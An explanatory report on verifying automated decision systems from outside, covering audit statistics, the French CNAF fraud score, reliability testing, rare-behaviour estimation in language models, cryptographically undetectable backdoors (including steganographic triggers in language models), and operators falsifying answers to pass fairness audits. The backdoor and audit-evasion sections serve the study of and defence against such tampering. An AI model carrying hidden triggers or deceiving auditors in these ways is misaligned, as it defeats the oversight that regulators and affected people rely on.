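# Verifying automated decision systems from outside: audits, transparency requirements and the problem of proving a negative

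## What outside verification is and why absence is hard to show

Outside verification is the checking of an automated decision system by people who do not control it. Such a system is software whose output decides or strongly shapes what happens to people. It can be anything from a fixed rule to a model that has learned its rule from data. The operator, the body that builds or runs the system, makes claims about it that auditors, regulators, courts, researchers and members of the public have to judge from outside. An audit is a structured way of doing this, in which someone other than the operator tests a stated claim against evidence. The most important claims tend to be negative: that the system does not fail badly, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it hides nothing.

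Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year. Its software scores each claim for the risk of overpayment, and staff investigate the claims that score highest. The agency has announced the rule behind the score, but a claimant under investigation may still doubt that the software runs that rule, or that the agency applied it to everyone rather than picking out her file. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountable Algorithms* that no amount of transparency about a rule removes this worry. She may also ask how often the score flags a claim with nothing wrong in it, and whether an official could change a score without leaving a trace. (Specialists in voting machines ask for a related guarantee, software independence, under which an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome.) Finally, the program might contain a hidden behaviour that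 appears only under conditions the examiner does not know about or does not test. One example is a backdoor, such as a planted exception that lets through any claim carrying a secret code.

France has a much larger system of this kind. CNAF, the national family benefits fund, pays 13.8 million households a month. A risk score led to 166,000 of the fund's checks in 2024, according to its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a household and converts the sum into the probability of an overpayment of at least €600 that has run for at least six months.

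### Failure and manipulation

Some of the claimant's doubts concern unintended failure, and others concern manipulation, where somebody adapts to the checks. Kroll and colleagues mention a real case of each. A radiation therapy machine was approved based on its manufacturer's claims, but a subtle bug let it deliver unsafe doses, leading to six accidents and three deaths. That bug did not depend on whether anyone was testing the machine, whereas Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat an emissions test by behaving differently during the test.

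Random sampling is a good way to measure how often failures occur. Every year CNAF checks 6,000 files drawn at random. It found a large, long-running overpayment in 18% of the 12,000 files checked in the 2022 and 2023 rounds. If the draw works like a simple random sample, that figure is within about 0.7 of a percentage point of the true rate in a population more than a thousand times the size of the sample. The Cour des comptes, the French state auditor, examines how representative the sample is when it certifies the fund's accounts, so the evidence that the sample is random doesn't come only from CNAF.

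The same sample would do little against an official who had altered one file, because any given household has roughly a 1 in 2,300 chance of being drawn in a year. The official might also learn which files the auditor has drawn and correct them before the check begins. The sample would still be random, but its result would describe only the sampled files. Or the operator might control the draw. Kroll and colleagues point out that a computer can repeat a random choice thousands or millions of times within minutes until it produces a convenient result, and the final draw will look no different from an honest one. Audit manipulation means giving auditors different answers, data or software from those that real users get. Sampling offers some protection against this, but only if the auditor controls the draw and makes it after the operator can no longer change anything.

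### When proof of absence is possible

A negative can be proved when every case can be checked, although people often say it can't be. Suppose the agency's rule depends on ten yes-or-no facts. There are then 1,024 possible claims, and an examiner can run them all. If every score is right, the examiner has shown that the program never gives a wrong one. An outsider could also recompute each of last year's 100,000 decisions, given the rule and the true inputs.

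Checking every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical, however. Sixty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion billion combinations, and at a thousand queries a second the examiner would need over 36 million years. The examiner can instead reason about the program's structure. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes earlier CNAF models, whose code the newspaper *Le Monde* obtained under freedom-of-information law. Each possible value of each variable has a fixed coefficient, and the program adds the coefficients to reach a raw score between −12.89 and 9.83. Anyone with the code can find an upper limit on the score by adding up the largest coefficient for each variable. This shows that no household can score above that limit, without testing any households.

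Software verification extends this kind of reasoning to whole programs. Researchers use logic to prove that a property holds under all conditions, and have verified entire operating systems this way. But by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour, so in practice a proof usually requires a program designed with proof in mind. Even then, the proof shows only that the program matches its specification, which, as Kroll and colleagues stress, may still be unlawful or bad policy.

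A negative claim cannot be proved when the system's domain is open, meaning that nobody can list or reason through all the inputs it may meet. Change also puts proof out of reach. Some learning systems update their rule after every decision, so any disclosure is out of date as soon as the operator makes it. CNAF avoids this by freezing its model for several years, but the conditions in which the model is used still change. The version built in 2018 learned from data for October 2015 to March 2017 and stayed in use until January 2026, through reforms of both the in-work benefit and housing aid. Its replacement consists of two frozen models, one for periods before pre-filled income declarations were introduced and one for periods after. CNAF blends their scores in proportion to time, and the weights change every month until March 2027, so recomputing a household's score requires knowing the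 month as well as the code.

The remaining condition is the presence of an adversary, who can search for the cases that an open domain or a changing system leaves untested by accident.

### Substitutes for certainty

When proof is unavailable, an outside party can ask for something weaker, such as an estimate of the chance of failure. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which keeps a starting presumption until the evidence against it is strong enough. They compare that presumption with the burden of proof in law. If the law presumes that the benefits agency complies, the auditor has to find enough errors to overturn the presumption. If the law presumes the opposite, the agency has to supply enough cases without errors. The same small sample without errors could therefore clear the agency under the first rule but be far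 from enough under the second.

Another option is to check claims at random, so that anyone who cheats risks being caught. Tax authorities do this when they examine randomly chosen returns, since an evader cannot know whether his will be among them. Suppose an auditor rechecks a random 2% of the agency's claims, chosen after the scores are final. If a recheck would expose any alteration, an official who has altered one claim has a 2% chance of being caught, and one who has altered a hundred has a chance of about 87%. The method is therefore much better at detecting widespread tampering than a single altered claim, and its value as a deterrent also depends on the penalty.

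The last option is to prove that a stated computation took place. The agency can publish a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes a secret rule so that nobody can later change it unnoticed, and then prove that a given score came from that rule. Kroll and colleagues use the term "procedural regularity" for the resulting assurance that one announced set of rules governed every case. This addresses a claimant's suspicion that somebody singled her out. It does not reveal errors in the rule or a backdoor in the program, because the proof establishes only that the program was run faithfully.

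### What the examiner is allowed to see

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs, but not look inside the system. At the benefits agency, an auditor with this access could submit invented claims, vary one fact at a time and see how the score changes. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the system itself, by reading the code of a hand-written rule or examining the weights and activations of a neural network. Weights are the numbers set during training, and activations are the intermediate values the network computes on a given input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds grey-box access, which is a partial view of the system's internals, and outside-the-box access to materials such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

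How much access an audit needs is disputed. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act, Google said that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. They argue that such black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors and other failures that typical test sets miss, because the examiner must guess which inputs to try. An examiner who can read the code can see where the program branches and test those places. With a neural network, white-box access also allows much stronger automated searches for bad behaviour.

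Cen and Alur defend black-box access as a minimum because it protects trade secrets, works on any kind of model and costs less. Their main argument concerns attribution: an output that the auditor obtains from a system is definitely evidence about that system, while other kinds of evidence are less conclusive. They accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur describe a minimum and the other paper asks for more where the stakes are high. But the attribution argument holds only if the auditor's queries reach the live system, and an operator could send them to a specially prepared copy instead.

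### Disclosure and verification

Disclosure releases information. Verification tests a claim. People easily run the two together, because a disclosure looks like an invitation to check.

Foxglove, a legal campaign group, got the UK Department for Work and Pensions to explain its benefits fraud score. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* concludes that caseworkers receive a randomised mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases, and that, to the best of the group's knowledge, the algorithm does not cause unfair targeting of disabled people. That may well be right, but the department's explanation is a disclosure. Verification would mean taking the records of which caseworker received which case and testing whether the mix was random.

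CNAF went further in January 2026 and put its source code online. According to CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the release shows the variables, their weights and how the program combines them. A reader can learn, for instance, that receiving the minimum income benefit raises a household's score for periods before pre-filled declarations. But the release did not settle a dispute already in court. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a French digital rights association, told the court that the published model had been in use only since January 2026. CNAF was still using the 2018 version at the date of the challenged decision, and it had not answered a request for that model when the association filed its observations.

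Outsiders had met the opposite problem in 2023, when CNAF gave *Le Monde* its current code with most of the variable names blacked out, along with full code for two older versions. As on the other occasion, the outsiders had genuine code for the wrong years. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper therefore concentrated on the model that had run from 2014 to 2020. They could show how it treated different kinds of household, but they could not obtain the case-level outcomes needed to test whether it wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

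Even the right year's code would not have been enough, because nothing in a file on a website ties it to the program running on the server. Identical code can behave differently too, since programs rely on other software and may respond to the time of day or to the files on the machine. Kroll and colleagues note that one line of code can change its meaning with the version of a single component. The code also doesn't contain the facts that the agency entered about a particular household. Logs don't reliably fill these gaps, as a log is an ordinary file that somebody can rewrite to record events that never happened.

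Learned models add a further difficulty because the code may show only how the model learned, not the rule it arrived at. CNAF published the learned weights, but La Quadrature du Net complains, as reported in Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là*, that it withheld the data that produced them. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that a model alone cannot account for a decision, because the decision results from a longer process of human choices and records. At CNAF, a human controller decides whether to open a check and may weigh practical matters such as the route of a day's home visits, so two households with the same score can be treated differently even when the software runs exactly as published.

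Even a careful reading of the right code can miss serious problems. Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users, went unnoticed for two years in software whose source code anyone could inspect. Programmers also enter annual contests to write code that misbehaves on purpose yet passes visual inspection. A claimant at the benefits agency would do better with the agency's record of her score and the inputs behind it, because she could then recompute the score from the published weights. A match would be good evidence about her own file but very little about anyone else's, and she would still have to trust that the agency had not written the record after the fact.

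The rest of this report reviews evidence on how much outsiders can verify without such trust. It covers, in order, statistics and computing theory, cryptographic proofs, election audits, experiments on auditors and observers, the record of audit laws, cases of false assurance, and the work of outside assessors inside AI companies.

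## What can be concluded from tests that find no failure

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 of the benefits agency's claims at random, rechecks them and finds every score correct. The auditor can conclude only that the software's error rate is probably below some limit, which a short calculation gives. The agency still can't say, as it would like to, that its software makes no errors.

Let p be the fraction of cases that are faulty. A single random check misses the faults with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

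1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With one claim in a hundred faulty, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding an error and 300 checks have a 95% chance.

To find the upper limit on the failure rate p, the auditor calculates the value of p at which n tests would all pass only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates how much failure-free testing safety software requires, an amount that grows tenfold with every tenfold cut in the failure rate.

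| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

The auditor's 3,000 clean claims therefore bound the error rate at 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such run in twenty would come out clean. But a clean run is poor evidence against rates well below the bound, since software that fails once in 10,000 cases would pass all 3,000 tests 74% of the time. Even a rate of 0.1% would affect 13,800 of the 13.8 million households that CNAF pays.

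### Ultra-high reliability

For aircraft controls or nuclear plants, one failure in a million hours may be far too many. Engineers often aim for about one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a single computer would have to run without failure for some 340,000 years to support a claim that it meets that target.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an even stricter case, in which a program is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

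Extrapolating from the decline in failures as programmers remove bugs can show how many more removals a program needs, but finding those bugs by testing can take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six bug removals. On the fitted trend, the program would meet the target after 23 removals, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

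Systems that make few decisions an hour are much easier to test. The requirement limits failures per hour, so software that receives fewer inputs can fail on a larger share of them and still meet it. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program receiving one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing if the tester could run ten inputs a second. They set this case aside because such programs aren't usually real-time systems, but a system that scores benefits claims is similar. At that speed, an auditor with a copy of the software could run a million claims in little more than a day. Finding the right answer for each claim would take longer. A computer can quickly recompute a published rule, but an investigator has to establish whether the fund overpaid a household.

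Another idea is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program from the same specification and the system acts on the majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 93 million hours, and estimating this wouldn't require testing it for that long. But if the failures are not independent, Butler and Finelli show that the chance of a system failure within an hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1%.

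There is good evidence that programmers' mistakes are not independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Hatton later estimated from the same data that voting among three versions reduced failures by a factor of five to nine, as Daniels and Tudor (2022) report in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. If versions had failed independently at the average rate, voting would have reduced failures by a factor of several hundred.

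Redundancy helps, but it doesn't remove the need for testing. Two versions might share a fault that makes them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of tests would probably not reveal it, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

### Prior evidence, and failures during a test

Other evidence may support some of what tests alone cannot establish. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a stated belief about the failure rate and adjusts it by a calculable amount after each test without a failure.

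*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) considers software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand, and it had a simulator that could produce realistic emergencies. An assessor who starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure, one fewer than under the conventional calculation. A more favourable starting belief reduces this number further, but only a very favourable one reduces it much. In the same model, someone who wants to claim a failure rate below one in a million after only 3,000 failure-free tests must start out as confident as if they had already seen almost three million.

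Littlewood and Wright give a formula for software that runs continuously. If a program has run for t hours without a failure, and nothing was known about its reliability beforehand, the chance of it running another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A program that has run for a year without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving another year. For a 99% chance, its failure-free record must be 99 times as long as the period ahead. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote about ultra-high dependability in 1993 and, according to Daniels and Tudor, acknowledged that nobody can confirm it numerically.

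An assessor might draw a stronger prior from how the developers built the software, or from a proof that rules out some kinds of fault. Ladkin and Littlewood point to work that makes more practical predictions by combining a failure-free operating history with evidence that the program has no faults. An outside party, though, gets much of this evidence from the operator and needs to check it too.

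If the software failed partway through the reactor test, programmers would fix the fault. One proposal was then to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the original test. This ignores the failure, and if the operator can keep repeating the test, even bad software will eventually pass. The proposal looks strict because it also gives no credit for the earlier successes.

Littlewood and Wright count the failure even after the software is repaired. One failure raises the total requirement from 4,602 demands to 6,635. If the software fails on demand 1,000, it must then complete 5,635 more demands without failing, which is a longer test than the original. If it fails on demand 4,602, it needs only 2,033 more.

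Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule that states the target as a prediction, such as a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. This rule also requires 4,602 clean demands at first, but one failure raises the total number of demands to 9,229. Even if the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the next test must be longer than the first. Littlewood and Wright admit that neither rule allows for a repair that introduces a worse fault. In any audit where the operator can fix problems and resubmit, a clean final round is likewise weaker evidence if there were failures before it, so the auditor should report those too.

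### How many miles would prove a driverless car safe?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, applies the same calculation to driverless cars. Its benchmark for human drivers is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, quotes the report's estimate that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

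At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to a statement by Paddock reported in Fortune (2016). That was less than half of 1% of the requirement. By the same arithmetic, 100 million miles without a death would show only that a fleet's rate was below three per 100 million miles, a limit nearly three times the human rate. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

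Crashes are much more common than deaths, so comparing crash rates takes fewer miles of driving. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, read from RAND's graph that about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, would be enough. He argued that crashes might be the more important measure because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that keep many crashes from being fatal. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it assumes that driverless cars' crashes are no deadlier than human drivers'. A car that seldom crashed, but crashed at full speed, could do well on crash rate and still kill more people.

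### Assumptions that fail in practice

The rule of three applies only if the software's chance of failing is the same in every test and in later use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in use must follow exactly the same distribution as the inputs in the record. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating record contains no such combination, because nobody counts maintenance as normal use. If the combination turns up occasionally in a new application, the software will fail there despite its clean record. (The problem is worse when an adversary chooses the inputs.)

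Even knowing which conditions matter can be hard. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the program had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. They also describe a program that runs correctly 65,535 times before a counter overflows on the next run.

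Daniels and Tudor conclude from such cases that many models of software reliability do not deserve confidence. Standards bodies are also divided. IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, accepts statistical evidence about software, while the aviation standard DO-178C does not assign failure rates to it. Daniels and Tudor quote Ladkin and Littlewood's answer that a program which fails in certain circumstances will always fail when they recur exactly, but it is uncertain when the program will meet them. That seems right, and the leap-year example is partly a case of unrepresentative testing, since a test period without a leap day doesn't resemble long-term use. But the answer helps only if testers know how inputs arise, and Ladkin and Littlewood doubt that anyone could show this for an operating system, even one with 100 million failure-free hours in its logs.

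An auditor who samples real cases does not have to guess what realistic inputs look like. CNAF, for example, draws 6,000 files a year from the households it pays. The result still describes only the period sampled, and a benefits reform could change the error rate the following year.

The examiner must also notice every failure. If he notices only half of them, 3,000 apparently clean tests bound the rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If he never notices some type of failure, the bound doesn't cover that type. For example, an auditor who examines only the claims an agency flagged will learn nothing about the overpayments the agency missed.

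Finally, the system must stay the same. Daniels and Tudor say any change to the software restarts the test, unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier data. An operator that often replaces its model may therefore never build a long record for any one version.

### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

Language models answer so many queries that even very rare failures matter. A model that gives a harmful answer to one query in a million would do so about once a day if it handled a million queries a day, and people send the most popular models billions of queries. Developers can't run enough ordinary tests to measure such rates for every behaviour they worry about, so researchers have been looking for ways to estimate these rates from smaller samples.

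A test can miss a failure because a model usually chooses its words with some randomness, and may refuse a request many times before complying. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models with publicly available weights. When the model always chose its most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so the figures depend on its accuracy.

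Angell and colleagues then estimated these probabilities with far fewer samples, using importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change by weighting each answer. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts for a thousandth. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Finding no harmful answer in 500 ordinary samples would only show that the rate is likely below 0.6%.

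However, the method needs white-box access, and its main result is a probability for one request. Harmless-looking changes in wording could shift that probability by several orders of magnitude.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used the worst queries in a small test set to predict what would happen across many more. They estimated each query's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers fitted a line to the top ten and extended it to estimate the worst query's score in a much larger set.

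When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, this fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

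These forecasts can tell a developer roughly how dangerous the worst query will be, but they are too imprecise to certify a low failure rate. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users' queries change after release or when people adapt their prompts to the model.

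An outside party with only black-box access can instead break a rare event into a series of more common ones, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Suppose one prompt in ten gets a reply longer than 1,000 words. The tester makes small random changes to those prompts, keeps only the new prompts whose replies also exceed 1,000 words, and finds the length that one in ten of these replies exceeds. The chance of a reply longer than that is about one in a hundred, and the tester can repeat the process to estimate the chance of rarer events. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers could estimate the probability of extremely long replies, including from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

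Those probabilities apply to prompts that the researchers generated from another model's vocabulary, and they depend on which model that is. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. They contrast their method with OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which tests models on conversations like those of real users, though very rare events are hard to measure that way. So far, testers have had to choose between realistic prompts and good estimates of rare behaviour.

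Auditors may also want to see examples of a rare failure. *PosteriorBench* (2026) benchmarks methods that try to produce such examples efficiently, and its results suggest that progress has been slow. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy on those examples. The training can't start until sampling has produced the behaviour at least once.

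## What theory says about behaviour hidden on purpose

Random tests measure how often a system fails, as long as nobody has designed the failures to avoid the tests. If somebody has, an examiner needs to know whether any test could find the failures. Computing theory and cryptography give some answers, several of them discouraging.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no tool can determine, for every program, whether it contains a backdoor. The theorem applies to any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, but not to how the code is written.

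No tool can always tell whether scoring software lets through claims carrying a secret code, because it would also solve the problem of telling whether a given program ever finishes running, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Suppose an auditor at the benefits agency had such a tool. She could take any program P and write scoring software that behaves normally until a claim carries the code, then runs P and lets the claim through if P finishes. This software has the hidden behaviour only if P finishes, so the tool would tell her whether P finishes.

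The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as a proof of the upper limit on CNAF's household scores, or about programs designed with proof in mind. A general tool is also possible if it is allowed to return "don't know" for some programs.

The theorem does not apply to many learned models. A neural network of fixed size does a fixed number of calculations on each input and then stops. Its inputs have limited precision, so an examiner with unlimited time could test them all. The obstacle is the amount of computation this would take, and cryptographers know how to make a search too long for anyone to finish.

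### Backdoors that tests cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The model approves or refuses a loan based on the customer's name, age, income and address, and the amount requested. The bank checks the model's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company has planted a backdoor, and it sells customers a service that tells them how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model always approves the loan.

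A crude backdoor would store a password in the model and approve any application whose last digits matched it. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) describe two weaknesses of this design in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Anyone who reads the code can see the password, and anyone who learns it can use it.

Goldwasser and colleagues use a digital signature instead. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and the public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature. The company builds into the model a checking procedure that treats part of each application as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the procedure overrides the normal decision. Otherwise the model makes the same decision it would have made without the backdoor.

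Random testing has no realistic chance of hitting a valid signature. If one guess in 2¹²⁸ were valid, the rule of three would require about 10³⁹ clean tests to rule the backdoor out. A cleverer search wouldn't help, because finding any input on which the original and altered models differ would amount to forging a signature. Even an examiner with the model's full description could not trigger the backdoor, though he might well notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide. Seeing other customers' altered applications would not teach him how to alter a new one. Further training might not remove the backdoor either, because the company can rewrite any network, at a similar size, so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged.

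The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that an inspection of the weights and the training data would not reveal, but only for particular learning methods. In one of these, random Fourier features, the trainer passes each input through many cosine waves with randomly chosen weights, then learns how much each wave should count towards the decision. The company follows this method faithfully on the bank's own data, except that it draws the random weights so that one secret change to the input shifts every wave by about half a cycle. That shift reverses the sign of each cosine, which flips the decision.

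The weights look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who doesn't know the secret change. Distinguishing them from random numbers would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use these problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. However, this backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version. The secret change is the same for every input, so anyone who compares one altered application with the original can copy it.

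Such backdoors also undermine certificates of robustness. A robust classifier doesn't change its decision when its input changes slightly. Even if a training method always produced robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could produce a classifier that looked the same to the examiner but would change its decision on any input, given the right tiny change.

### How far these results reach

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but their proofs are narrower than this. For arbitrary models, they prove only that a backdoor is undetectable to an examiner with black-box access. Their white-box proofs cover methods that leave the first layer's random weights unchanged, whereas developers usually adjust all the weights during training. They describe the white-box result as a proof of concept and leave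 open whether such a backdoor would survive that adjustment.

Kalavasis and colleagues extended the white-box result to any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how, and a developer might use it to protect trade secrets. A very strong form, called indistinguishability obfuscation, lets the developer plant a backdoor that white-box access does not reveal and that nobody else can copy. But the proof compares the backdoored model with an honest model that has gone through the same obfuscation. It doesn't cover a developer who hands over the plain weights, so an auditor has good reason to insist on getting those weights.

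The same researchers applied the idea to language models. A prompt has no last digits to adjust, so they hid the trigger in its wording using steganography, which conceals one message inside another that looks innocent. They had to assume a suitable steganographic function is available, and they call their constructions "purely theoretical".

Black-box tests alone, however many there are, therefore cannot show that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. This does not imply that real models contain backdoors, or that ordinary backdoors escape detection. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a backdoor planted in one familiar way, by slipping doctored examples into the training data, would probably be detectable, because existing defences look for the statistical traces it leaves.

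### Making a backdoor useless

Since detection may fail, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The bank could require the company to prove that it ran an agreed training algorithm on agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because in the Fourier example the company cheated only there. The bank could supply those numbers itself, or several servers could generate them jointly, using a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest.

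Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. It is also useful only to a bank that knows which algorithm it wants and lacks the computing power to run it, because a bank that hires the company for its expertise has no agreed algorithm to check against.

Another remedy is for the bank to add noise when it uses the model. It makes several copies of each application, changes the details slightly at random and averages the model's outputs. Moving the loan amount up or down by a few random euros would destroy a signature in its last digits. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that two inputs that differ by much less than the scale of the noise will get almost the same output, however the company built the model. But the bank needs to know roughly how large the trigger's changes are. A company that knows the noise level can design a trigger with larger changes, and if the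 bank keeps adding noise to match, the model eventually becomes useless for honest applications.

### Changing a few answers

An operator may be able to pass an audit without a backdoor by giving the auditor false answers. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate the fewest false answers it needs. Their auditor compares how often a system gives a certain decision to each of two groups, a measure called demographic parity, and fails the system if the gap exceeds a limit.

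Suppose the benefits agency's software is allowed to flag women and men at rates up to 10 percentage points apart. The auditor submits 200 claims from each group. The software flags 62 of the women (31%) and 40 of the men (20%), so it should fail. If the agency reports two of the flagged women as cleared, the gap falls to 10 points and the software passes.

One false answer can move the gap by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the number of queries from the smaller group. To bring the gap down to the limit, the operator must therefore change at least (gap − limit) × n_min answers. Unbalanced audits are easier to cheat. If only 40 of the 400 claims came from women, one false answer about a woman would move the gap by 2.5 percentage points.

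The auditor can include some secret check queries, or canaries, whose answers she already knows. She might have put them to the public version of the service earlier, posing as an ordinary user. Say that the operator changes m of the n answers, that there are k canaries, and that each has a probability q of going unrecognised. The chance of catching at least one false answer is then

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

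This is the formula for finding a failure by random checks, with qm/n in place of the failure rate. If two of 400 answers are false and the operator never recognises a canary, 20 canaries give about a 10% chance of detection and 100 give about 39%. If the operator recognises half of the canaries, the 39% falls to 22%. The formula treats the canaries as independent draws. By an exact count, the auditor would need to know 311 of the 400 answers in advance to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the two false answers, which would leave little reason for the audit.

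### Hiding the questions

Two false answers are enough only because the agency knows which claims the auditor will count. Godinot and colleagues therefore hide the audit inside a larger set of queries. The auditor and the agency might agree on 2,000 claims. The agency answers all of them and publishes a cryptographic commitment to its answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor then picks 400 at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which.

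She does this with private information retrieval. For each answer, she sends an encrypted list with a one in the position she wants and zeros everywhere else. The operator multiplies its database by this list without decrypting the list, and she decrypts the result to get the answer. In tests, a retrieval from an eight-gigabyte database took less than four seconds.

If the 2,000 claims are balanced and have the same 11-point gap, the agency can reduce it to 10 points by changing ten answers. That is the same share as two in 400, so canaries would be no more likely to catch it. But the gap among the auditor's 400 claims will differ by chance from the gap among all 2,000 and will exceed the limit about half the time, so the agency must change more than ten answers to pass reliably. Erasing the gap completely would take 110 changes, and 20 unrecognised canaries would have about a 68% chance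 of catching this.

Godinot and colleagues estimated the benefit on data about credit-card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech. They trained a classifier on each dataset, supposed that an operator wanted to hide half of the gap, and used the formulas to calculate the chance of detection. With 50 canaries, of which the operator would recognise a fifth, hiding the audit set had these effects:

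| Gap to hide | Detection in an ordinary audit | Detection with a hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|
| Race, reoffending data | 68% | 90% |
| Gender, credit data | 20% | 36% |
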